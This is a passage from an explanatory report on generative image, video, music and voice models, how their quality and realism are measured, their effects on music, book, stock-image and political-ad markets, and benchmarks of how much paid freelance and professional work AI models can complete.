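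That model gave users no way to ask for anything in particular. Later models also receive a text prompt, and Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, described a way to make the prompt count for more. The network estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

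Suppose the estimates for one point in the picture are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. If s is 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the software uses 0.95. A higher s makes pictures fit the prompt better but look more alike.

### Why Stable Diffusion could run at home

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and early diffusion models processed all of them at every step. Training the most powerful of these models would have taken a single data-centre chip 150 to 1,000 days, according to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Much of that computation went into fine detail that people barely notice.

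Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained a separate network to compress pictures and restore them with little visible loss. The diffusion model works only on the compressed version. When it finishes, the second half of the compression network turns the result into a full picture. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 by 512 pixel picture to 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than in the original.

Training still required a data centre. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a month of training on a cluster of 4,000 chips. But a gaming computer could then use the trained model to make a picture in a few seconds.

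### What video adds

An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192 frames. If a model generated each one separately, a person's jacket could change colour from one frame to the next. The network therefore has to compare frames as it removes the noise, so that objects keep their shape and move smoothly.

*A Survey of AI-Generated Video Evaluation* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to generate video. One treats the whole clip as a single block, with time as a third dimension beside height and width. Another, which needs less computation, processes each frame as a picture and then adds a layer that works only along the time dimension. Researchers have also generated small, choppy clips first, then used other models to sharpen the frames and add new ones between them. Many early video models were adapted from image models, including one based on Stable Diffusion.

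### The milestones

| Date | System | What it could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | DALL-E (OpenAI) | Draw unlikely combinations from a sentence, such as an armchair shaped like an avocado |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Make pictures with 16 times as many pixels, and change one part of an existing picture |
| July 2022 | Midjourney (public test version) | Give anyone with a chat account polished, artistic pictures |
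| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Run on a home computer |
| February 2024 | Sora (OpenAI, announced) | Make up to a minute of video in which a scene holds together as the camera moves |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o images (OpenAI) | Write legible text in a picture, arrange 10 to 20 objects, and revise the picture in conversation |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 (Google) | Generate speech and sound effects along with the video |
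| September 2025 | Sora 2 (OpenAI) | Put a real person into a scene, with matching speech and more believable physics |
| May 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | Change real footage in response to a series of requests |

Some of these models don't use diffusion. The first DALL-E turned pictures into tokens and predicted them one after another, as GPT-3 does with words. OpenAI returned to this approach for GPT-4o's images, which come from the same model that handles the conversation. That probably helped it follow long, detailed requests.

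Sound made video much more useful, especially for clips of people talking. Android Authority's *Google's newest Gemini Omni model* (2026) describes Veo 3's lip-syncing as nearly perfect. When OpenAI released Sora 2, it said that a missed basketball shot would now bounce off the backboard, while earlier video models might have made the ball jump into the hoop. OpenAI thought Sora 2 might be the "GPT-3.5 moment for video", according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

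OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close its short-lived Sora service, which used a lot of scarce computing power. It set closing dates of 26 April for the app and 24 September for developers' access, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

Other companies kept improving their video models. Google's Veo 3.1 accepted only text and still pictures, but Gemini Omni also accepts video and sound, so someone can film a street and ask for different weather or an extra character (Engadget's *Google's Gemini Omni can generate 'anything from any input,' starting with video* describes such edits). Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November 2026. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that it makes 15-second clips, up from 10 seconds, with more natural speech. Built-in sound is now standard among leading video models, and clips run for 15 to 30 seconds,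 according to *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (Sutter, 2026).

### Music and voices

Music models, like image models, compress their data first, because a four-minute song at CD quality has more than 10 million numbers in each stereo channel. OpenAI's Jukebox, released in April 2020, could sing in recognisable styles but took about nine hours to produce one minute of muffled audio. In March 2024, Suno released a model that turned a short description into a two-minute song with lyrics and vocals in well under a minute. A year later, Suno's songs could last eight minutes.

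In January 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which could copy a person's voice from a three-second recording. They had trained it on 60,000 hours of speech to predict compressed sound tokens, much as a language model predicts text. Commercial services offered voice cloning the same year. Google has been more cautious with video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) says the model can change what people say in existing footage, but that Google was restricting this while it worked out how to offer it safely.

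### Measuring quality when no answer is right

Researchers can't mark a generated picture as correct or incorrect, so for years their main score was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. An older network, trained to recognise objects in photographs, converts each picture into 2,048 numbers called features. The FID measures how much the two sets differ in their average features and in how those features vary.

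With only one feature, the formula would be

FID = (difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

If the feature averages 5 in real pictures with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 in generated ones with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is (6 − 5)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. A lower distance is better. Comparing the standard deviations penalizes a model that lacks variety, such as one that makes the same perfect face again and again. The full version also compares how features vary together.

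Ho, Jain and Abbeel reported an FID of 3.17 on a standard set of tiny pictures, better than most rivals in 2020. The score depends on which real pictures the generated ones are compared with, and it worsened to 5.24 when they used pictures the model hadn't trained on.

The FID lost favour as models began to work from prompts. It doesn't check whether a picture matches its prompt, and it can't score a single picture. Its features come from a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so they are poorly suited to judging a watercolour or a page of text. The FID can also contradict people's preferences. People preferred SDXL, a larger model Stability AI released in 2023, to earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, but its FID was worse. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) still reports the FID, along with a newer distance and a separate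 score for how well pictures fit their prompts.

Companies now compare their models mainly by human votes. A website gives the same prompt to two models and shows a visitor both results without naming the models, and the visitor picks one. Software turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of comparisons.

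On Arena, the best-known of these sites, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led the image ranking in late November 2026 with 1,430 points, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led the video ranking with 1,540, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). First place can reflect a very small lead. The second-ranked image model had 1,414 points, so the leader should beat it only 52% of the time.

Progress during the year was much larger than that. Google and OpenAI tied for the top video score in January with 1,370 (Arena, 2026), and ByteDance led in May with 1,457 (Arena). The November video leader should beat the January leaders about 73% of the time. For images, the top score in February was 1,248 (OpenEnvision Lab, *Multimodal Arena*, 2026), so the November leader should beat the February leader about 74% of the time.

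These percentages are rough, because ratings change as new models and voters arrive. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 had 1,328 points in mid-October, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), and 1,305 six weeks later. Ratings from different sites aren't comparable. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had 1,479 points on Arena in October but 1,211 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in mid-2026. Voters also choose what they like, so a pretty picture may beat a more realistic or accurate one.

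### Can people tell what is real?

Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined results from 56 papers in which a total of 86,155 people tried to tell generated material from real. On average, they were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The averages were 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for sound, but none was clearly better than chance because the uncertainty was large.

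Close-up faces were the first generated images that people couldn't reliably tell from real ones. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid (2022) showed 315 people a mix of real faces and faces from StyleGAN2, a 2019 system that doesn't use diffusion. The participants correctly judged whether a face was real 48% of the time. Another 219 people, who received some training and were told after each answer whether it was correct, were right 59% of the time. A third group rated the generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

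That test was an easy case for StyleGAN2, which only had to make cropped faces with the same framing. Microsoft researchers (2025) used a wider range of pictures in an online quiz. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and got 62% right. They did best on portraits of people and worse on landscapes. The quiz included whole scenes, which give a model more chances to make a visible mistake, so the higher score than in the 2022 study doesn't mean that generators got worse.

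The change with newer models is clearer for voices. Kimberly Mai and colleagues (2023) played speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people, who spotted 73% of the generated clips. When Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid (2025) tested clones from a current commercial service, people identified only about 60% as generated. They also judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. The 73% and 60% detection rates partly reflect how suspicious listeners were, since someone who called every clip fake would catch all the fakes.

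The best-known result for music is less dramatic than it sounds. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos reported that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries couldn't tell generated music from human music. Each person heard two generated songs and one human song, and had to identify all three correctly to pass. Someone guessing by coin toss would fail 87.5% of the time. Someone who guessed "human" four times out of five would pass only about 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) and fail about 97%. The result is therefore consistent with listeners who couldn't hear a difference and mostly assumed that songs were human.

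*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) tested whether listeners who heard one Suno song and one human song could pick out the generated one. They succeeded 53% of the time when the researchers paired songs at random and 66% when the two songs were similar. Comparing similar songs probably makes odd vocals or sound quality easier to notice.

How well people can spot AI-generated video depends a lot on the clips and the viewers. In a 2024 survey by the polling firm HarrisX, more than 1,000 American adults watched four Sora clips and four real ones, and most guessed wrong on five of the eight. In January 2026 Runway tested its own video generator, Gen-4.5, on 1,043 people. They were right 57% of the time, and fewer than one in ten did clearly better than guessing. Runway had a commercial interest in that result, and its clips lasted only five seconds. *Video Reality Test* (2025) used clips of people cutting,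 tapping and brushing objects close to a microphone, where sound and touch have to match exactly. Human experts were right 81% of the time, while the best AI model tested was right only 56% of the time on clips from Veo 3.1 Fast.

### What still went wrong

A generated video can look real and still show something impossible. Saman Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical events, such as a ball rolling into an object or paint spreading across glass, and gave video models the start of each recording to continue. A model would score 100 if its continuations matched the real footage as closely as two recordings of the same event matched each other. No model reached 30, and the original Sora, which made the most realistic-looking clips, scored 10.

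Human movement is hard to generate for similar reasons. In January 2026, The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* described a test of Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. Journalists asked each model for nine dances, including the Macarena, the chicken dance and a Mexican folklórico dance. Someone danced in 35 of the 36 clips, but none showed the requested dance. A choreographer called one clip "staggeringly lifelike" even though it lacked the requested movement.

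Eleven of the clips also had visible faults, such as clothes that changed or a head that turned separately from its body, but this was much better than in The Markup's first attempts in late 2024. Detailed step-by-step instructions didn't make the dances more accurate. A patient user might have done better, since the journalists made only one attempt per prompt and wrote all the prompts to suit Sora 2, but chance alone is unlikely to explain 0 successes out of 36.

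Exact composition improved more. GenEval, a test from 2023, uses software to check whether pictures match simple prompts, such as four clocks or a dog to the right of a teddy bear. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got the number of objects right 35% of the time and their positions right 4% of the time. OpenAI's GPT Image 1, the 2025 model behind GPT-4o's images, scored 85% and 75%. A real advertisement or diagram may have a dozen such requirements, so the chance of at least one error is higher.

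The leading video models of 2026 have some of the same weaknesses. In May, Google DeepMind listed complex motion, perfectly accurate text and full consistency through a series of edits as remaining problems for Gemini Omni Flash. K-Dense, a company that tested Gemini Omni on science videos, found that a few large labels came out well, but crowded labels and handwritten equations turned into gibberish convincing enough that a student might not notice. The company kept every label sharp by having an image model draw a correct diagram first and then using Omni only to animate it.

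## What happened when media became cheap to make?

In music and books, the supply of generated work grew much faster than demand. In stock images, by contrast, customers bought so many generated pictures that total sales rose sharply, but artists who didn't use AI sold less.

### Music

The streaming service Deezer has used its own software since January 2025 to detect fully AI-generated songs. The number it detects each day grew ninefold in less than two years. The table's 2025 figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* and Deezer (2025). Its 2026 figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* and The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*.

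| Date | Generated songs per day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| November 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% |

The AI-generated songs now uploaded in one day would take about six months to play, at three minutes each. But such songs made up only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams in April 2026, and 85% of those streams were fraudulent, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*. Real people listening to AI-generated songs therefore accounted for about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

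Fraud helps explain why people upload so many songs that hardly anyone plays. Streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool, so someone who uploads songs and has bots play them can take money that would have gone to other musicians. According to The Decoder, a North Carolina man pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million this way with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

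Listeners may be more interested in generated songs than the gap between uploads and streams suggests. Deezer keeps these songs out of its recommendations and playlists, so its users rarely come across them by chance. The upload figure also covers only new songs, while the streaming figure includes decades of older music.

Of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from competitors in October 2026, 57% already had at least one generated song in their library, according to The Straits Times. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had none. Saving one song doesn't show much enthusiasm, though. A song made with Suno also reached number one on the US iTunes chart in April, but Simpson points out in *Daily deliveries keep increasing* that it may not have needed many sales, because few people still buy music there.

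### Books

Amazon listed about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month in 2020 and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. Growth varied by subject, with travel books up ninefold and education books slightly down. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran previews of 48,193 books through an AI-text detector, which flagged about 30% of the new books in 2023 and over 60% at the peak in 2025.

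Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as a book's appeal to readers, not its literary merit. They measure it mainly by the number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long the book has been on sale, and they checked that this number closely follows sales. Books with AI text got 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, and had worse sales ranks and lower star ratings.

Most of that gap exists because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. When the same author published books with and without AI, the AI books still did worse, but by much less. This difference shrank between 2023 and 2025, probably because the models improved.

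Average quality fell, but readers could still gain from having more books. If a category grows from 1,000 new books a month to 3,000 and the share worth reading falls from 10% to 5%, readers have 150 worthwhile books to choose from instead of 100. Something similar happened on Amazon, where books ranked below about the top 200 in each category and month were better than before, though the top 200 were not.

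To estimate the benefit, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay. In the simplest version of their model, it is proportional to

ln(1 + e^(appeal of book 1) + e^(appeal of book 2) + …)

In a version of the model that also treats books as close substitutes for each other, AI books raised surplus by an estimated 7% in 2025. But the model counts every book as adding to surplus, however bad it is, so including AI books can only raise the total. It also leaves out the time people waste on bad books. The model can therefore suggest how large the gain might be, but it can't show whether readers gained at all.

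The estimate has also changed a lot. In January 2026, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) used a different comparison and put the eventual gain at a quarter to a half. The latest summary, in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), gives no percentage and describes the gain as modest.

AI-written books may have hurt writers even if they helped readers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked the full text of 14,419 self-published novels for AI writing and matched them to daily Amazon sales. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but only 12% of sales. However, their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

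Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared books' revenue in their first 90 days on sale. Between 2023 and 2025, revenue per book for novels with no AI text fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre where AI arrived latest. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from other books, but other changes in each genre could have contributed.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether AI has displaced human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before ChatGPT published more books after 2023. But they counted books rather than income, and an author can publish more while earning less from each one.

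### Pictures

The best evidence on stock images comes from a large platform that began allowing AI-generated pictures in December 2022, as long as artists labelled them. It kept its ban in some categories, such as pictures containing brand names. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used those categories as a comparison group. For example, if sales rose 10% where the ban remained and 50% where it didn't, they would attribute the extra 40 percentage points to AI.

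Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the newest estimates:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Buyers seem to have found more pictures that suited them. Lower prices can't explain the extra sales, because prices on the platform are fixed. The average quality of images made without AI rose by 2%, which suggests that weaker artists left. These estimates have also changed, since the 2025 version put the rise in total sales at 39%. They may overstate the harm to other artists if some of those artists moved to subjects where the ban remained.

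Established illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, also posted significantly less after a major image generator launched, and their pictures attracted fewer bookmarks (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*). The paper looked at artists who didn't adopt AI as a main tool. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next, which was hard to achieve with image generators.

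Freelancers lost work early on. Xiang Hui and colleagues (2024) compared freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to AI on the freelancing site Upwork. After ChatGPT came out, writers and editors got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. After image generators came out in 2022, designers and illustrators got about 4% fewer jobs and earned about 9% less. Ozge Demirci and colleagues (2025) studied over a million job posts and found that image generators had cut demand for image work by 17%. These studies cover only the first year or so, when the tools were much weaker than they are now.

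### Film and advertising

Generative AI can sharply reduce production costs. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said in July 2025 that it had helped finish a shot of a collapsing building in the series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than the usual methods. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that image generators had saved it $6 million on marketing pictures. Both companies wanted to look innovative, and neither published detailed accounts.

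Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, said a scene that once cost $2 million to film could now cost about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). But AI hasn't reduced what advertisers pay to show the finished ad.

Political campaigns adopted generated video quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in the 2024 US elections. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) reports $187 million for the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much. That money promoted nearly 300 advertisements, an average of over $600,000 each, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*. Republican candidates and groups accounted for more than 90% of the spending.

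The total includes ads that used AI only for a background shot, as well as deepfakes, which show real people doing or saying things they never did. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a deepfake made by Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas that showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender.

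Paxton lost, as did many other candidates supported by AI-generated advertisements. Strategists quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) didn't think the advertisements had been decisive. That is weak evidence, because nobody knows how those candidates would have done without the advertisements.

### Copyright, labels and trust

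A business may avoid generated work, even when it is good enough, because the business can't own the copyright. The US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements, and writing a prompt doesn't count. A company that generates a mascot from a prompt may therefore be unable to stop a competitor from copying it.

Copyright could also make the models more expensive. AI companies argue that training on protected books is fair use, which needs no permission or payment. One test of fair use is whether the new product harms the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge suggested that flooding the market with competing books could count as harm, but found no evidence of it in that case. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer their results as evidence on this question. Their sales data came from a major publisher, and publishers have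 a stake in the outcome of such cases.

Many people also value a work less once they know AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful if the label credited AI. In 13 other experiments with over 3,000 people in total, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust.

This gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. None of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample carried a disclosure about AI text. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated content but doesn't tell readers. Hiding AI use can backfire, as when the publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an analysis found that AI had written most of it.

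Without labels, readers may also suspect that human-written books are AI-generated. Dibia found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4% of 863 critical Amazon reviews, including some reviews of gardening books. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing.

Platforms and governments are moving unevenly towards disclosure. Deezer labels generated songs and planned to let users hide them from search results starting in December 2026. Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, bans them. About 30 US states regulate deepfakes in campaign advertising, though not all require a disclaimer, and no federal law requires campaigns to disclose AI use. By 11 October, only 27% of the AI advertisements the Wesleyan researchers had found carried a disclaimer. Talarico's own advertisements ended with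 a statement that humans, not AI, had made them.

Labelling pictures as AI-generated doesn't always put buyers off. The stock image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied labelled every generated picture, and its total sales still rose. A journalist who needs a picture of someone filling up a car probably cares less about who made it than a music fan who wants to follow a singer cares about who made a song. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that people replay generated songs they like but feel much less attached to the artists behind them.

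### Did generated work serve neglected niches?

Supporters of generated media argue that it serves people the old market neglected because making media for them cost too much. Goldberg and Lam found some evidence for this in 2025, when they reported that image production and sales grew proportionally more in small markets than in large ones. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, thinks AI could let candidates with little money make campaign videos and get attention they would otherwise miss, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026).

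Something similar happened on China's leading platform for commissioned art after an advanced image generator leaked. The leak cut the cost of making anime-style pictures more than other kinds. Relative to other kinds, average prices for anime-style pictures fell by 64% and orders rose by 121%, mainly because more people ordered cheap pictures for personal use. Researchers also estimated that revenue rose by 56%, but this is harder to accept at face value because the changes in price and orders alone would imply a fall of about 20%.

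However, small markets are also where human artists are most at risk. Goldberg and Lam found that production had shifted almost completely to AI in some niche markets on the stock image platform.

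## How much other work can the same models do?

By November 2026, the best model could complete about two in five freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, up from one in forty a year earlier. People use AI for a very wide range of tasks, but for almost every task, most people who do it still work without AI.

Economic applicability is the share of paid tasks for which a model is good, reliable and cheap enough to be worth using. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers have estimated it by rating job descriptions, comparing models' finished work with that of professionals, and measuring time horizons in fields other than software.

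### Rating job descriptions

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much of a job's work AI could speed up, which they called exposure. They used O\*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. People and GPT-4 separately rated whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. A task was directly exposed if a chatbot alone could meet this standard, and exposed with added software if meeting it would require building a tool around the model.

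Suppose a job has 20 tasks, of which three are directly exposed and seven are exposed with added software. Its exposure score is 15% if only the three count, 50% if all ten count, and 32.5% if each of the seven counts as half a task. These numbers are close to the averages that Eloundou and colleagues found across American jobs.

In their best-known result, which uses the half-weight version, about 80% of workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were. About 15% of all tasks were directly exposed. With added software, the share was 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's ratings.

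The results depend heavily on how much hypothetical software the raters count. In the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49% did when the raters included tools that people might build.

Nobody ran a model on the tasks, and the raters knew language models much better than they knew most of the occupations. The score doesn't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one, and it doesn't account for the tools' price or when people might start using them. Under the rule, a task that AI could do in half the time counts the same as one it could do in a hundredth of the time. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledged that a job may be more than a list of tasks, in which case their analysis would largely fail.

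### What workers use AI for

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues compared exposure with American workers' reported use of generative AI. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation. Workers ticked the tasks they did, then the ones they regularly used generative AI for.

People used AI for many tasks, but for most tasks only a minority of the people doing them used it. For about 40% of tasks, more than a fifth of the people who did the task used AI for it, but more than half did so for only 2.8% of tasks. The highest rates, about 61%, were for reading documents to gather technical information and preparing research reports. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients.

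Rates for whole occupations were much higher, with about one in six occupations above 70%, because anyone who uses AI for even one task counts as a user. If 30% of workers used AI for each of five tasks, and their choices were independent, 83% would use it for at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). The true figure would be lower, because the same people tend to use AI for several tasks.

Exposure scores predicted use moderately well. Scores that assumed added software explained 50% of the variation in use between occupations and 44% between tasks, compared with only about 5% and 7% for scores based on a chatbot alone. The scores that assumed added software probably did better because many of the tools that raters had to imagine in 2023 now exist.

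Bick and colleagues also used the scores to predict how many workers in each occupation would use AI. Some of the predictions were far off:

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
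| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers may have less freedom than chief executives and teachers to try new tools, and their employers may forbid them to put confidential data into a chatbot. A low rate of use therefore doesn't prove that a model would do the task badly. Some of these rates may also come from very few people, since the analysis included any occupation with at least 20 responses, and I am suspicious of the figure for construction equipment operators.

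Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explained only 11% of the variation in use, while the task and the worker together explained 44%. Age, sex, race and education accounted for little of the differences between workers. Users with at least six months' experience used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. They may have learned to apply it more widely, or they may have been keener from the start.

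Surveys probably miss some AI use, because people may not notice AI built into other software. Their results can also depend on how they define a task. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 workers about just ten tasks. Of the workers who did a given task, 25% to 57% used AI for it, with the lowest rate for maintaining records.

AI companies' chat logs seem like a more direct measure, but they usually don't show the user's occupation. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract may look like an editor. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include that task in O\*NET.

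### Comparing documents with an expert's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark OpenAI used to test models, covers 44 occupations, including jobs in finance, health care and government. The occupations were chosen because they are well paid and at least 60% of their tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, such as making a spreadsheet or slides from supplied files. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average.

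For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. They particularly liked its layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right.

A score of 50% would mean that experts preferred the model's work or called a tie in half of the comparisons, not that the model could do half of an expert's job. Graders agreed only 71% of the time, and some could probably guess which work was the model's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. More importantly, each request contained everything the model needed to know. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context, and real work often starts with finding out what the client wants.

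Epoch AI tried to include more of that missing work by testing models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, with an average of 65% on the marking scheme. The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two named in the title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research group's work is a small sample, but these models are much newer than those in the first GDPval results, and they still fell short on less clearly defined jobs.

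### Completing a whole project

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and video games. Each comes with the client's brief, any files needed and the professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200, though a few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

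Three people compared each AI submission with the professional's. The AI's work passed only if a majority thought it met the brief at least as well as the professional's did, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 available, so they were cheaper than average. Many failures were basic. About 18% of submissions had corrupted files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

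Scores rose quickly in 2026. The July results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November results from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Reported | Model or agent | Projects completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
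| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Part of the rise up to July came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a computer with over 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

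Failed attempts also cost money, so a model that can complete some projects may still cost more than hiring a person. At its 15.8% success rate, Fable 5 would have cost about $950 per acceptable result if it had spent its full $150 budget on every project, compared with an average human price of $633. The true cost was lower, because the researchers set the budget so that most projects wouldn't use it up. But the calculation leaves out the time someone would spend finding the one acceptable result in six. At Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate, the same spending would come to about $360 per acceptable result.

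Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work, because the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both the index and GDPval to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could automate a whole profession.

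### Why the first scores were so far apart

In October 2025, models appeared close to matching experts on GDPval but able to do almost none of the work in the Remote Labor Index. The main reason is probably that the two tests contain different kinds of work. GDPval includes many reports, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit a language model. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index involve work such as 3D models, video and sound. To do them well, an agent has to operate graphical software and notice when something looks or sounds wrong. The few successes on the Remote Labor Index in 2025 were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and simple data visualisation, where models were already strong.

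The two tests also set different standards. A GDPval grader could prefer a model's report to a human's even if both needed changes, while a freelance project had to be good enough for the client to accept. For example, a client couldn't use a floor plan with one wall in the wrong place, even if the rest was right.

The length of the projects seems to contribute much less to the low scores. Freelance projects take people longer than GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate on these projects was flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need increased.

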